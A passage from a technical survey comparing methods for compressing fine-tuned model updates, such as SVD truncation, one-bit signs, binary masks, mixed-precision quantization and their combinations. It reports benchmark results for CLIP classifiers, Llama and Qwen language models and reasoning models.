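| 8 | 20 | 86.2 | 3.9 | 80.3 |
| 16 | 36 | 87.4 | 6.8 | 86.6 |
| 32 | 70 | 88.2 | 12 | 87.5 |
| 64 | 136 | 88.5 | 23 | 88.4 |
| 128 | 270 | 89.0 | 43 | 88.9 |
| 256 | 538 | 89.1 | 84 | 89.2 |

From rank 64 upwards, the 4-bit version scores about as well as plain truncation and takes up a sixth of the space. At rank 8, its MNLI score drops from 83.7 to 47.7. The results don't show whether the rounding or the unequal ranks caused the drop.

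The largest setting averages 89.2 and takes up 84 megabytes, 6% of the 1.36 gigabytes needed for the full update, which averages 89.4. Most of that saving comes from rounding. Ryu and colleagues stored the full update with 32 bits per number, and rounding its entries to 4 bits without truncation gave an average of 89.3 with 169 megabytes. Truncation then halved the size. The 84 megabytes would be about 12% of a 16-bit copy, the usual format today. Truncation is a better way to get from 169 megabytes to 84 than harsher rounding, since rounding the whole update to 2 bits lowered the average to 71.0. Later methods give the stronger components more bits than the weaker ones.

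### Noise tests and image generators

Ryu and colleagues also tested the model's sensitivity by multiplying weights by random factors. Mild noise hardly altered the outputs when applied to the entries of the update, but the same factors altered them much more when applied to the whole fine-tuned weights. They took this as a sign that updates are highly redundant. However, the factors change each number in proportion to its size, and update entries are far smaller than the weights. Adding noise of equal absolute size to either the update or the weights would produce the same model, so the test mainly confirms that updates are small.

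They then compressed four image generators. Three were publicly available versions of a text-to-image diffusion model, fine-tuned to draw in the styles of Disney films, the game GTA 5 and Studio Ghibli. The fourth was an adapted StyleGAN, an older kind of model. For each model they generated 40 images before and after compression, with the same random seed, and used LPIPS to measure how different the images looked.

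| Model | Full size | LPIPS, rank 4 | LPIPS, rank 8 | LPIPS, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney diffusion | 3.44 GB | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.159 |
| GTA 5 diffusion | 3.44 GB | 0.365 | 0.327 | 0.305 |
| Ghibli diffusion | 3.44 GB | 0.345 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| StyleGAN | 364 MB | 0.305 | 0.291 | 0.281 |

The rank-4 updates of the diffusion models take up 3.7 megabytes, about 0.1% of the full size, and the sample pictures keep the subject and general style. Quadrupling the rank brought the Disney images 28% closer to the originals but the StyleGAN images only 8% closer. Ryu and colleagues give no distances for the base models, so their results don't show how much of the change in style survived.

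### Dolly: higher scores after truncation

The strangest result concerns Dolly, a family of models that the data and software company Databricks made by fine-tuning the open Pythia models on about 15,000 instructions with answers written by its employees. Ryu and colleagues compressed two Dolly models and ran eight tests with no examples in the prompt. The table shows the average score and the scores on four of the tests for the version with 6.9 billion weights. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag and PIQA require choosing a sensible continuation or solution, and LAMBADA requires predicting the last word of a passage.

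| Test | Base (Pythia) | Fine-tuned (Dolly) | Truncated to rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 61.2 | 63.1 | 65.9 |
| HellaSwag | 63.9 | 68.6 | 69.1 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 74.4 | 77.0 |
| LAMBADA | 67.1 | 62.7 | 67.0 |
| Average of all eight | 58.1 | 59.3 | 60.7 |

The truncated model kept the accuracy gains from fine-tuning and reversed the losses. At rank 32 the average was slightly lower, at 60.3, and accuracy on LAMBADA had fallen to 65.6, so some of the forgetting seems to come from the weaker components. Shrinking the whole update might have had a similar effect, as it did on GSM8K in Altaf's experiments, but Ryu and colleagues didn't try it.

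The reported score for the smaller Dolly, with 2.8 billion weights, rises from 54.6 to 57.0 over seven of the tests. Much of this rise comes from an averaging error. The uncompressed model's score is a geometric mean, the kind Databricks publishes, while the truncated model's is an arithmetic mean. With arithmetic means for both, the gain is about one point.

Ryu and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the model recovered its general ability and can still follow instructions. The tests are relevant only to the first claim. They measure knowledge and the prediction of plausible text, which the base model was already good at, and a model could do well on them while ignoring instructions. The evidence for the second claim is a single prompt asking for an explanation of convolutional neural networks. The base model kept repeating the word "Response", while the model with a 13-megabyte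 update gave a fluent answer.

*D-QRELO* reports a clear loss in a direct test on a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The test used IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. The base model scored 34.6 and the fine-tuned model 82.2. Truncating the update to an eighth of its size lowered the score to 75.4, which keeps 86% of the gain, and truncating it to a sixteenth lowered it to 58.1, which keeps 49%. Dolly's update was compressed far more severely, to about 0.05% of the model's size, but it came from much lighter training, so its loss could be larger or smaller.

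## CLIP image classifiers on twenty datasets: small losses at high compression

Unlike RoBERTa, CLIP has a true base score on classification tasks because it can classify images without fine-tuning. It was trained to match images with captions. To sort pictures of flowers, one writes a caption for each kind of flower, and CLIP picks the caption that best fits each picture. The base score is the accuracy of this zero-shot classification.

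In *Task Singular Vectors*, Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues truncated updates to three sizes of CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer (ViT) that cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 have 12 layers and use patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, and ViT-L-14 has 24 layers and uses patches 14 pixels wide.

The fine-tuned models come from *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024), for which Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues trained a separate copy of CLIP on each of twenty datasets. The smallest benchmark uses eight of these datasets, which cover car models, textures, traffic signs, scenes, satellite or aerial images (two datasets) and digits (two datasets). Larger benchmarks of 14 and 20 datasets add flowers, pets, food, tumour tissue, facial expressions, Japanese characters and other subjects. Each copy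 was trained for 2,000 steps of 128 images with the final classification layer fixed, so all of the gain from fine-tuning comes from weights that the base model also has.

### How many components the classifiers need

Each layer has four large matrices: the stacked query-key-value projection, the attention output projection, and two MLP matrices. Each matrix has 768 components in the two smaller models and 1,024 in ViT-L-14. Gargiulo and colleagues keep the same fraction of components in every matrix.

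Keeping 3% of the components, or 23 per matrix, lowered ViT-B-32's mean accuracy over the twenty datasets by 1.5%. The fully fine-tuned models average 91.37% and the base model 56.10%, so the truncated models keep about 96% of the gain from fine-tuning. ViT-B-16 lost 1.3% at the same setting, and ViT-L-14 lost 1.1% with 2% of its components. Both keep about 96% of their gain. RoBERTa-Large lost 1.2 points with 32 of its 1,024 components.

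TSV-Compress, the compression method of Gargiulo and colleagues, keeps 1/T of each update's components, where T is the number of datasets.

| Model | Datasets | Components kept | Base model | Full update | Truncated | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 8 | 12.5% | 48.26 | 92.83 | 92.62 | 99.5% |
| ViT-B-32 | 14 | 7.1% | 57.21 | 90.88 | 90.29 | 98.2% |
| ViT-B-32 | 20 | 5% | 56.10 | 91.37 | 90.64 | 97.9% |
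| ViT-B-16 | 8 | 12.5% | 55.34 | 94.64 | 94.47 | 99.6% |
| ViT-B-16 | 14 | 7.1% | 61.28 | 92.76 | 92.25 | 98.4% |
| ViT-B-16 | 20 | 5% | 59.73 | 93.17 | 92.53 | 98.1% |
| ViT-L-14 | 8 | 12.5% | 64.70 | 95.81 | 95.68 | 99.6% |
| ViT-L-14 | 14 | 7.1% | 68.20 | 94.29 | 94.04 | 99.0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 20 | 5% | 65.23 | 94.73 | 94.42 | 98.9% |

For ViT-B-32 on twenty datasets, truncation keeps (90.64 − 56.10) / (91.37 − 56.10) = 34.54 / 35.27, or 97.9%, of the gain from fine-tuning. Gargiulo and colleagues divide each truncated accuracy by the fine-tuned accuracy and average the results, which gives 99.1%. The loss is more than twice as large when measured against the gain (2.1% rather than 0.9%), but still small.

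The loss grows with the number of datasets, but the benchmarks also differ in which datasets they include and in the fraction of components kept. The effect of that fraction is clearer within the twenty-dataset benchmark, where keeping 5% of the components instead of 3% roughly halved ViT-B-32's loss, from about 1.5 points to 0.73.

Gargiulo and colleagues conclude that the updates are inherently low-rank. They infer this from accuracy rather than from the spectrum, so their results show that accuracy hardly depends on the tail of the spectrum, but not that the tail is small. The setting also favours truncation, because training was short (2,000 steps, compared with about 124,000 for RoBERTa on MNLI) and a classifier only has to rank the right label first. Models that generate long answers often lose more accuracy when their updates are truncated.

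### What the truncated updates take to store

Storing a given share of a square matrix's components takes about twice that share of the matrix's full size. An update that keeps 1/T of its components therefore takes about 2/T of its full size, and the updates for all T datasets together take about as much room as two full updates, whatever T is. With twenty datasets, each update keeps 5% of its components and takes about 10% of its full size. Gargiulo and colleagues give the same figures, with updates at 10% of their original size and total storage of about two models.

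The total stays constant only because each added dataset reduces the number of components kept for the others. With eight datasets, each update keeps 12.5% of its components and takes up 25% of the storage of the full update. With two datasets, truncating a square matrix saves no space.

Most of CLIP's matrices are not square, which makes the components cheaper. The stacked attention matrix is 3n by n, the output projection is n by n, and each MLP matrix has sides of 4n and n. A layer therefore has 3n² + n² + 4n² + 4n² = 12n² entries. Keeping n/T components of each matrix takes about

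(n/T)(4n + 2n + 5n + 5n) = 16n²/T

numbers. All T updates together take 16/12, or 1.33, times the size of the original matrices, and an update cut to 5% of its components takes 6.7% of its full size. The base model takes up space as well, which brings the total to about 2.3 models.

*Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis by Crisostomi (2026), describes the method as shrinking each update by a factor of T. The number of components shrinks by that factor, but storage shrinks by a factor of T/2 for square matrices and about 3T/4 for CLIP's matrices.

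### Binary masks instead of components

Wang and colleagues had already compressed the same models with TALL-masks, which doesn't use the SVD. It adds the updates for all the datasets into one merged update and stores that once. For each dataset, it also stores one bit per weight, which determines whether to apply the merged change to that weight or keep the base weight.

Suppose fine-tuning on dataset t changed a weight by d, and the merged change is s. Leaving the bit off gives an error of |d|, and turning it on gives an error of |s − d|. The better choice is therefore to turn it on when

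|d| ≥ |s − d|,

that is, when this dataset's change is at least as large as the combined change from all the others. If three datasets change a weight by 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, the merged change is 0.4. The first dataset's bit is on, so it gets 0.4 in place of 0.5, and the other two get zero. In practice, Wang and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by a factor between 0.2 and 0.6, which turns on more weights. They choose the factor for each dataset on held-out images.

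The table compares the two methods on twenty datasets. Its masks use TIES, a way of merging updates that drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts.

| Model | Full update | Truncation | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 91.37 | 90.64 | 91.11 |
| ViT-B-16 | 93.17 | 92.53 | 93.05 |
| ViT-L-14 | 94.73 | 94.42 | 93.91 |

Masks score about half a point higher on the two smaller models and half a point lower on the largest. The pattern is the same with 14 datasets, but with eight, masks score slightly higher on all three models.

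Masks require storing one full update, plus one bit per weight for each dataset. With 32-bit weights, twenty datasets take 1 + 20/32, or about 1.6, times the size of one update. Wang and colleagues report that masks shrank the whole ViT-B-32 collection, including the base model, from 57.0 to 8.2 gigabits. By the count above, truncated updates take 1.33 times the size of one update, so they need less space than masks when there are eleven or more datasets.

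Using a mask also requires the merged update, and adding a dataset changes that update and therefore every mask, whereas a truncated update needs only the base model. Masks save no storage when there is only one fine-tuned model.

Wang and colleagues also tried keeping only the largest entries of each update and setting the rest to zero. They gave this method the same storage as the masks, enough for about 8% of the entries with twenty datasets, not counting the space needed to record the entries' positions. ViT-B-32 averaged 83.4% accuracy, keeping 78% of the gain. Truncation keeps 98% of the gain in less space, so for these models a few directions represent an update much better than a few entries do.

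### What the averages hide

Some of the twenty datasets lose much more accuracy than the average. Gargiulo and colleagues plotted ViT-B-32's accuracy on each dataset against the fraction of components kept. Between the smallest fraction and the full update, mean accuracy rose by about 6 points. It rose by roughly 20 points on the texture dataset, DTD, and by 10 or more on car models and flowers, but by only a few tenths of a point on MNIST's handwritten digits and on STL10, a set of everyday objects.

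The number of categories doesn't explain these differences. The scene dataset SUN397 has 397 categories but varied by only about 4 points, while KMNIST has ten Japanese characters and varied by about 6. Someone who needs to recognise car models should test truncation on cars instead of relying on the mean.

Using the same fraction for every matrix also hides differences between them. In *AdaRank*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) counted the components needed to capture 95% of the energy in MLP updates from the eight-dataset benchmark. Updates for SUN397 required more components than those for MNIST or the house-number dataset SVHN. The first layer required more than the last, but the count varied more between datasets in the last layer. Gargiulo and colleagues suggest choosing the rank separately for each task in future work.

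Son, Jung and Baik (2026), in *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging*, extended the test to 30 and 50 datasets. Their system has to infer which dataset each picture belongs to. For each dataset, it runs 32 example pictures through the base model, takes the SVD of the resulting feature vectors and keeps the strongest directions. It assigns a new picture to the dataset whose directions capture the most of its feature vector, then adds that dataset's truncated update to the base model.

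With 30 datasets, ViT-B-32 averaged 90.0%, compared with 93.1% for the separate fine-tuned models. With 50, it averaged 80.2% against 90.8%, and each update kept only 2% of its components, about 15 per matrix. Some of the loss comes from sending images to the wrong update. The routed system scores 0.5 points lower with eight datasets and 2.0 points lower with twenty than the results of Gargiulo and colleagues, who assumed that the dataset was known. It is unclear how much of the 10.6-point loss with 50 datasets is due to truncation. Three mask methods that used the same routing did worse, at 72.2% to 76.7%.

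Son and colleagues also tested T5-large, a language model, on seven text tasks, where the average fell from 88.8 to 84.4. Most of the drop came from WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy there fell from 79.2% to 55.0%, while no other task lost more than 3.3 points. The mask methods scored between 49% and 59% on WSC, so truncation is probably not the main cause of the drop there.

### Adding truncated updates into one model

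Model merging avoids the choice between updates by adding all of them to the base model at once. The simplest version, Task Arithmetic, uses

W + α(ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_T)/T,

where a constant α sets the scale. On twenty datasets, a merged ViT-B-32 scores 60.52%, only 4.4 points above the base model, because each update disturbs what the others do.

Gargiulo and colleagues found that truncating the updates before adding them, when done alone, makes the merged model slightly worse. If the tails were mostly noise, truncation should have reduced this interference. The table gives the accuracy of merged ViT-B-32 models as a percentage of the fine-tuned accuracy.

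| Treatment before adding | 8 datasets | 14 datasets | 20 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 72.1 | 66.8 |
| Truncation | 75.2 | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| Decorrelation | 82.6 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| Truncation and decorrelation | 92.3 | 87.9 | 84.3 |

On the two other models, truncation alone lowered the score in five of six cases and made no difference in the sixth.

Decorrelation makes the directions of different updates perpendicular to one another. It puts the output directions of all the updates side by side as the columns of one matrix U, takes the SVD U = PDQᵀ, and replaces U with PQᵀ, the closest matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. It does the same for the input directions.

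Truncation helps here because it leaves few enough directions for all of them to be perpendicular. A 768-dimensional space holds at most 768 perpendicular directions. Twenty full updates have 20 × 768 = 15,360 directions, but truncating each update to 38 components leaves 760. Crisostomi likewise attributes the benefit of combining truncation with decorrelation to the distortion that decorrelation causes in full-rank updates. With both steps, one merged ViT-B-32 scores 77.07% on the twenty datasets. The merged model is no larger than the base model and keeps about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning, compared with 98% for separate truncated updates.

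Lee and colleagues questioned whether the strongest components are the right ones to merge. They left one dataset's update out of a merged model and added its components back one at a time. The strongest components lowered the loss on their own dataset the most, but some raised the total loss across all datasets. For example, components from MNIST helped with house numbers but hurt texture recognition. When Lee and colleagues gave every component the same strength, the harmful ones were spread almost evenly through the spectrum. Strong components therefore seem to interfere mainly because their large singular values magnify any conflict already present in their directions.

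The AdaRank method gives every component an on-off switch. It sets the switches so that the merged model makes confident predictions on unlabelled test images, while also tuning the scale of the updates. For eight datasets on ViT-B-32, adding up the strongest 16% of each update's components gave 68.8% accuracy. Letting AdaRank drop components from that group raised this to 87.5%, and letting it choose from all components raised it to 87.9%, close to the separate models' 90.5%. Almost all of the improvement was therefore possible without components outside the strongest 16%.

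The switches account for only part of AdaRank's gain. Tuning only the scale raised the accuracy of full updates from 69.1% to 80.1%, and tuning only the switches raised it to 79.9%. AdaRank also adapts to the test images, although 1% of them was enough to reach 81.2%. These results are not evidence against truncation when a server adds only one update to the base model, because the strongest components of each update were also the most useful for its own dataset. Strength is a much poorer guide to which components to keep when several updates share the same weights.

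## Language models for mathematics, code and chat: larger losses

A language model solving a word problem writes hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it, and one wrong number can ruin the answer, whereas CLIP only picks a label. If compression caused an error in one step in a hundred, independently of the others, a ten-step solution would have no such errors about 90% of the time, and a hundred-step solution only about 37%.

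In *Delta-CoMe*, Ping, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy language models lose when their fine-tuning updates are truncated. They took public models with 7 and 13 billion weights that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematics, code, conversation and questions about images, and compressed each update to a sixteenth of its size.

### What fits into a sixteenth of the storage

At 16 bits per number, an update matrix with m rows and n columns takes 16mn bits. Keeping k components with b bits per number takes bk(m + n) bits, leaving out the few singular values. A storage ratio of 1/16 therefore requires

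bk(m + n) = mn.

With b = 16, the truncated update to a 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix has 128 components, about 3% of the total. Updates to the 4,096 by 11,008 MLP matrices of Llama-2-7B have about 187. The table shows how the 7-billion-weight models scored with these truncated updates. SafetyBench contains multiple-choice questions about safety, and TruthfulQA contains multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. GQA and TextVQA contain questions about pictures.

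| Test | Base | Fine-tuned | Truncated | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11.0 | 55.2 | 43.2 | 73% |
| MATH | 2.9 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 64% |
| HumanEval | 38.4 | 70.7 | 56.7 | 57% |
| MBPP | 47.6 | 69.2 | 65.7 | 84% |
| SafetyBench | 41.7 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | 38.9 | 44.6 | 42.5 | 63% |
| GQA | none | 62.0 | 57.7 | – |
| TextVQA | none | 58.2 | 53.3 | – |

Truncating the language models' updates lost more than a quarter of the gain on GSM8K and over two fifths on HumanEval, whereas the CLIP classifiers kept about 96% of their gain with a similar fraction of components. The vision-language model has no base score because its base model reads only text.

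The 13-billion-parameter models did better on some tests. They kept 79% of the gain on GSM8K and all of it on MBPP, but only 54% on MATH and 57% on HumanEval.

The worst result came from OpenChat, a chat model fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning had raised its GSM8K score from 52.2 to 77.1, and truncation lowered it to 50.5, slightly below the base model, so the share of gain retained is −7%. Ping and colleagues do not explain the drop. Possibly the strong components have side effects that weaker ones normally correct, so applying only part of an update could do worse than applying none of it. On HumanEval, however, the same truncated model kept 53% of its gain.

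### A second set of truncation results

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ImPart*, truncated updates to several 13-billion-parameter models at four storage ratios. They tested WizardMath on GSM8K, WizardCoder on HumanEval, and Llama-2-Chat on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions.

| Update stored | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17.8 | 32.3 | 19.0 |
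| 1/64 | 50.4 | 56.7 | 25.0 |
| 1/32 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 26.1 |
| 1/16 | 58.4 | 55.5 | 27.4 |
| 1/8 | 61.4 | 54.3 | 25.3 |
| Full update | 64.0 | 59.8 | 33.6 |

WizardMath kept 71% of its gain even at 1/64, which leaves about 40 of the 5,120 components in a square matrix. The HumanEval scores show no such trend, but the four truncated scores differ by at most five problems.

Ping and colleagues had tested the same WizardMath model at 1/16 and got 54.2 on GSM8K, four points lower. The two groups' scores for the uncompressed model agree, so the difference apparently comes from details of the implementation.

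Multiple-choice scores can greatly overstate how well a truncated chat model converses. Ping and colleagues found that Llama-2-Chat-13B, with its update truncated to 1/16, kept 95% of its gain on SafetyBench and 97% on TruthfulQA, both run as multiple-choice tests. Yang and colleagues found that it kept 57% on IFEval, where it had to write the answers. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a chat model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 32.1% of these comparisons with its full update and 17.2% with an update truncated to 1/32.

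Yang and colleagues also tested DARE, a method that deletes entries of the update at random and scales up the rest. If it keeps one entry in 32, it multiplies each of those kept by 32, so the expected output stays the same and many of the errors cancel in the long sums of a matrix product. At every ratio, WizardMath scored 0.4 to 3.3 points higher on GSM8K with DARE than with truncation, so random entries preserved its skill at least as well as the strongest components did. On IFEval, DARE fell to 8.9 at a ratio of 1/64, far below the base model, while truncation scored 25.0.

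The paper's own method, ImPart, deletes individual entries of the singular vectors instead of whole components, and deletes fewer from the stronger components. At 1/32, it averaged 32.2 over ten tests, compared with 30.1 for truncation and 38.6 for the full updates.

### BitDelta: one bit for every weight

Truncation stores a few directions precisely and discards the rest. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, do nearly the opposite. They replace the update by

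αS,

where S records only whether each entry is positive or negative, and α is one number for the whole matrix. The best α in the Frobenius norm is the average absolute value of the entries. The result usually has full rank, and at one bit per weight it takes a sixteenth of the storage of a 16-bit update.

A small example shows when this works better than truncation:

```
update        one-bit version
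2  −1         1.5  −1.5
1   2         1.5   1.5
```

Both singular values of the update equal √5, so truncation to rank 1 keeps half the energy. The one-bit version is off by 0.5 in each entry, which leaves an error energy of 1 out of 10. In general, it captures a fraction of the energy equal to

(average absolute entry)² / (average squared entry).

If the entries are normally distributed, this is 2/π, or 64%, regardless of the spectrum. By comparison, the strongest 128 components of a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix hold about 11% of its energy, and those of a real update hold more.

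Liu and colleagues then adjust α for each matrix to match the compressed model's outputs to those of the fine-tuned model on 800 short samples of web text. This takes about ten minutes for a model with 70 billion weights. They compare BitDelta with truncation on Llama-2-7B Chat. In MT-Bench, a judge model scores multi-turn conversations out of ten.

| Version | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
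| Base model | 13.6 | 39.0 | – |
| Fine-tuned | 22.7 | 45.3 | 6.56 |
| BitDelta | 20.2 | 45.0 | 6.47 |
| Truncated, rank 128 | 17.8 | 43.9 | 5.68 |
| Truncated, rank 128, then trained | 11.8 | 43.3 | 5.85 |
| Truncated, rank 16 | 7.1 | 42.6 | 4.73 |

Rank 128 takes as much storage as BitDelta for a square matrix of this size. Training the truncated factors further on the web text lowered the GSM8K score below the base model's. The factors contain millions of adjustable numbers, whereas BitDelta adjusts only one per matrix. Web text also has little to do with word problems, so the training may have fitted the factors to the samples and made the model worse at mathematics.

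Liu and colleagues left the word embeddings and output layer uncompressed, so the whole update file shrank from 13.48 to 1.24 gigabytes, a factor of 11 instead of 16.

*Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* replaces the single α with a separate scale for each row or column. With this change, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 70.2% on five multiple-choice tests, compared with 69.3% for the uncompressed model. But the paper doesn't report scores for the base model, and base models often do well on these tests, so the result is weak evidence of how much of the fine-tuning was preserved.

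### Storing more components with fewer bits

Ryu and colleagues rounded the singular vectors to save space, but rounding can also make room for more components. In the storage equation above, halving b doubles the number of components that fit in the same space. Ping and colleagues varied the precision for WizardMath-7B while holding storage at 1/16.

| Bits per number | Components kept (of 4,096) | GSM8K |
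|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 43.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 512 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 682 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 50.6 |

Going from 16 bits to 3 raised accuracy by 8.5 points. Both versions include the strongest 128 components, but the 3-bit version stores them less exactly, so the improvement must come from the 554 components that the 16-bit version discarded. This is consistent with Altaf's experiment, in which removing the tail of a Qwen update lowered accuracy on the same test. At 2 bits, the extra components no longer made up for the coarser rounding, although the drop of 1.2 points is only about 16 problems. A one-bit setting scored 45.6, the same as BitDelta in the main comparison, so it was probably BitDelta itself.

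Delta-CoMe, Ping and colleagues' method, gives the stronger components more bits. It stores the first 2 components with 8 bits per number, the next 32 with 3 bits, and as many others as fit with 2 bits. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the budget is 128 × 16 = 2,048 bits, counted per pair of vector entries. The first two groups use 16 and 96 bits, which leaves room for 968 components at 2 bits. Delta-CoMe therefore keeps about 1,000 components, nearly a quarter of the total, compared with 128 for truncation at 16 bits.

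Delta-CoMe rounds with GPTQ, a standard method that uses sample inputs to choose rounded values and adjusts later values to compensate for errors in earlier ones. The table shows the share of the gain each method retained on the 7-billion-weight models.

| Test | Truncation | BitDelta | Delta-CoMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73% | 78% | 96% |
| MATH | 64% | 71% | 93% |
| HumanEval | 57% | 59% | 89% |
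| MBPP | 84% | 85% | 94% |
| SafetyBench | 77% | 99% | 102% |
| TruthfulQA | 63% | 39% | 142% |

BitDelta almost fully preserved the gain on SafetyBench but did little better than truncation on code. Delta-CoMe lost much less on mathematics and code than either method. OpenChat scored 74.8 on GSM8K with Delta-CoMe, compared with 50.5 with truncation. Ping and colleagues fitted fifty compressed versions of Llama-2-7B on an 80-gigabyte processor that could not hold eight uncompressed ones.

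More of the improvement on GSM8K came from keeping more components than from varying the precision. Storing everything at 3 bits scored 51.8, and the mixed-precision scheme scored 53.6. Ping and colleagues also chose the scheme by its GSM8K score, which favours it on that test. Output errors are better evidence for mixing precisions. In the value projections of WizardMath's middle layers, the mean squared error was 0.0065 with a single precision and 0.0021 with three precisions. It was between 0.018 and 0.020 for both truncation and BitDelta.

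### Choosing the number of bits

Ping and colleagues found their scheme by trial. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled SVD-based Delta Compression via Quantization Error Minimization*, derive the number of bits from the output error. Suppose rounding changes the input directions from vᵢ to v̂ᵢ. The output directions are perpendicular, so the squared errors of the components add up, and the total for an input x is

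σ₁²((v₁ − v̂₁)ᵀx)² + σ₂²((v₂ − v̂₂)ᵀx)² + ….

At a given precision, the second factor in each term varied little between components in the matrix examined, while σ² fell steeply. The same rounding therefore does far more damage in a strong component than in a weak one. As a rule of thumb, one more bit halves the rounding error and quarters its square, so a component that is twice as strong should get about one more bit.

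Their method, PrinMix, estimates these errors on 128 samples of web text for each component and each possible precision. A solver then chooses one precision per component to minimise the total error within the storage budget. Zero bits means dropping the component, so ordinary truncation is the case where the only choices are 0 and 16 bits. In one key matrix, the chosen precisions followed the order of the singular values closely but not exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.95. PrinMix also refits the output directions before rounding them, to compensate for errors in the rounded input directions. Compressing a model with 7 billion weights takes 1.1 hours on one processor.

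### Reasoning models

Ping and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024, most of which had fairly small updates. Xiong and colleagues tested newer models, including two that DeepSeek trained on long worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. The table gives scores at a storage ratio of 1/16. MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH, and AIME 2024 is a set of thirty much harder competition problems.

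| Model and test | Base | Fine-tuned | Truncation | BitDelta | Delta-CoMe | PrinMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 70.6 | 86.0 | 72.2 | 1.4 | 82.4 | 82.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 16.7 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, MATH-500 | 76.4 | 87.4 | 57.2 | 82.8 | 76.5 | 80.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME | 3.3 | 40.0 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 31.1 |
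| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 84.8 | 94.8 | 70.3 | 84.0 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, HumanEval | 72.0 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, GQA | none | 60.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.4 | 52.4 |

Truncation left the 14-billion-weight reasoning model 19 points below its base model on MATH-500, and the mathematics model 14.5 points below its base model on GSM8K. In both cases, discarding the entire update would have given a higher score than keeping its strongest components. The coding model kept 80% of its gain from fine-tuning.

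Xiong and colleagues link these differences to the size of the updates, which also seemed to matter for RoBERTa. The median norm of an update matrix was 4.0 in the coding model, 26.1 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 41.5 in the vision-language model, whose score fell to zero. Update size doesn't fully explain the differences, since BitDelta ruined the smaller reasoning model but beat PrinMix on MATH-500 with the larger one.

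PrinMix's advantage over Delta-CoMe is less certain than its advantage over truncation. Each AIME problem counts for 3.3 points, so PrinMix's 6.7-point lead on the 7-billion-weight model is a difference of two problems. Averaged over eight tests, PrinMix scored 74.0 and Delta-CoMe 71.9. PrinMix needed more storage to preserve reasoning fully. With PrinMix compression, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 76.8 on MATH-500 at a ratio of 1/32 and 83.2 at 1/16. It matched the uncompressed model only at 2/16 and 3/16, where it scored 85.8 and 86.4.

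Truncation still performed poorly with twice the budget. *D-QRELO* gives results at a ratio of 1/8, or 256 components for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The fine-tuned models solved more AIME problems in these tests than in those of Xiong and colleagues, at least partly because they could write up to 20,000 tokens instead of 8,192.

| Model and test | Base | Fine-tuned | Truncated | Share of gain retained |
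|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH | 2.6 | 89.6 | 39.2 | 42% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME | 0.0 | 44.2 | 4.7 | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, MATH | 62.4 | 92.7 | 60.3 | −7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME | 8.3 | 67.5 | 17.7 | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 16.8 | 40.5 | 23.0 | 26% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, IFEval | 39.4 | 83.2 | 76.3 | 84% |

The last two rows come from a single truncated model, which kept most of its ability to follow instructions but lost most of its gain on LiveCodeBench's programming problems. Difficulty seems to matter even within one subject. After compression with *D-QRELO*'s own method, the reasoning models generally lost more of their gain on harder MATH problems than on easy ones, most clearly in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Random deletion, which had worked well for WizardMath, lost an average of 86% of the gain over twelve tests of newer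 models, compared with 36% for truncation.

### Combining signs and components

D-QRELO first stores the signs of the update, as BitDelta does, then subtracts this one-bit version from the update and truncates what remains. Each stage takes a sixteenth of the full storage. A comparison over those twelve tests shows how much the combination helps. The loss is the share of the gain that is not retained, except for a vision-language model without a base score, where it is a share of the whole score.

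| First stage | Second stage, applied to the remainder | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | None | 58.7% |
| Signs | None | 56.1% |
| Truncation | Truncation | 35.6% |
| Truncation | Signs | 9.0% |
| Signs | Truncation | 6.2% |

Each method alone loses more than half the gain, but the two combined lose less than a tenth. The third row is ordinary truncation at a ratio of 1/8, because truncating the remainder adds the next-strongest components. *D-QRELO* attributes the success of the last row to the remainder's smaller numerical range. The two methods also have complementary weaknesses. Signs give every entry the same size, so they represent a strong component badly where it makes some entries much larger than others. Truncation misses a tail that spreads over thousands of directions. At the same 1/8 ratio, Delta-CoMe lost 14.0%.

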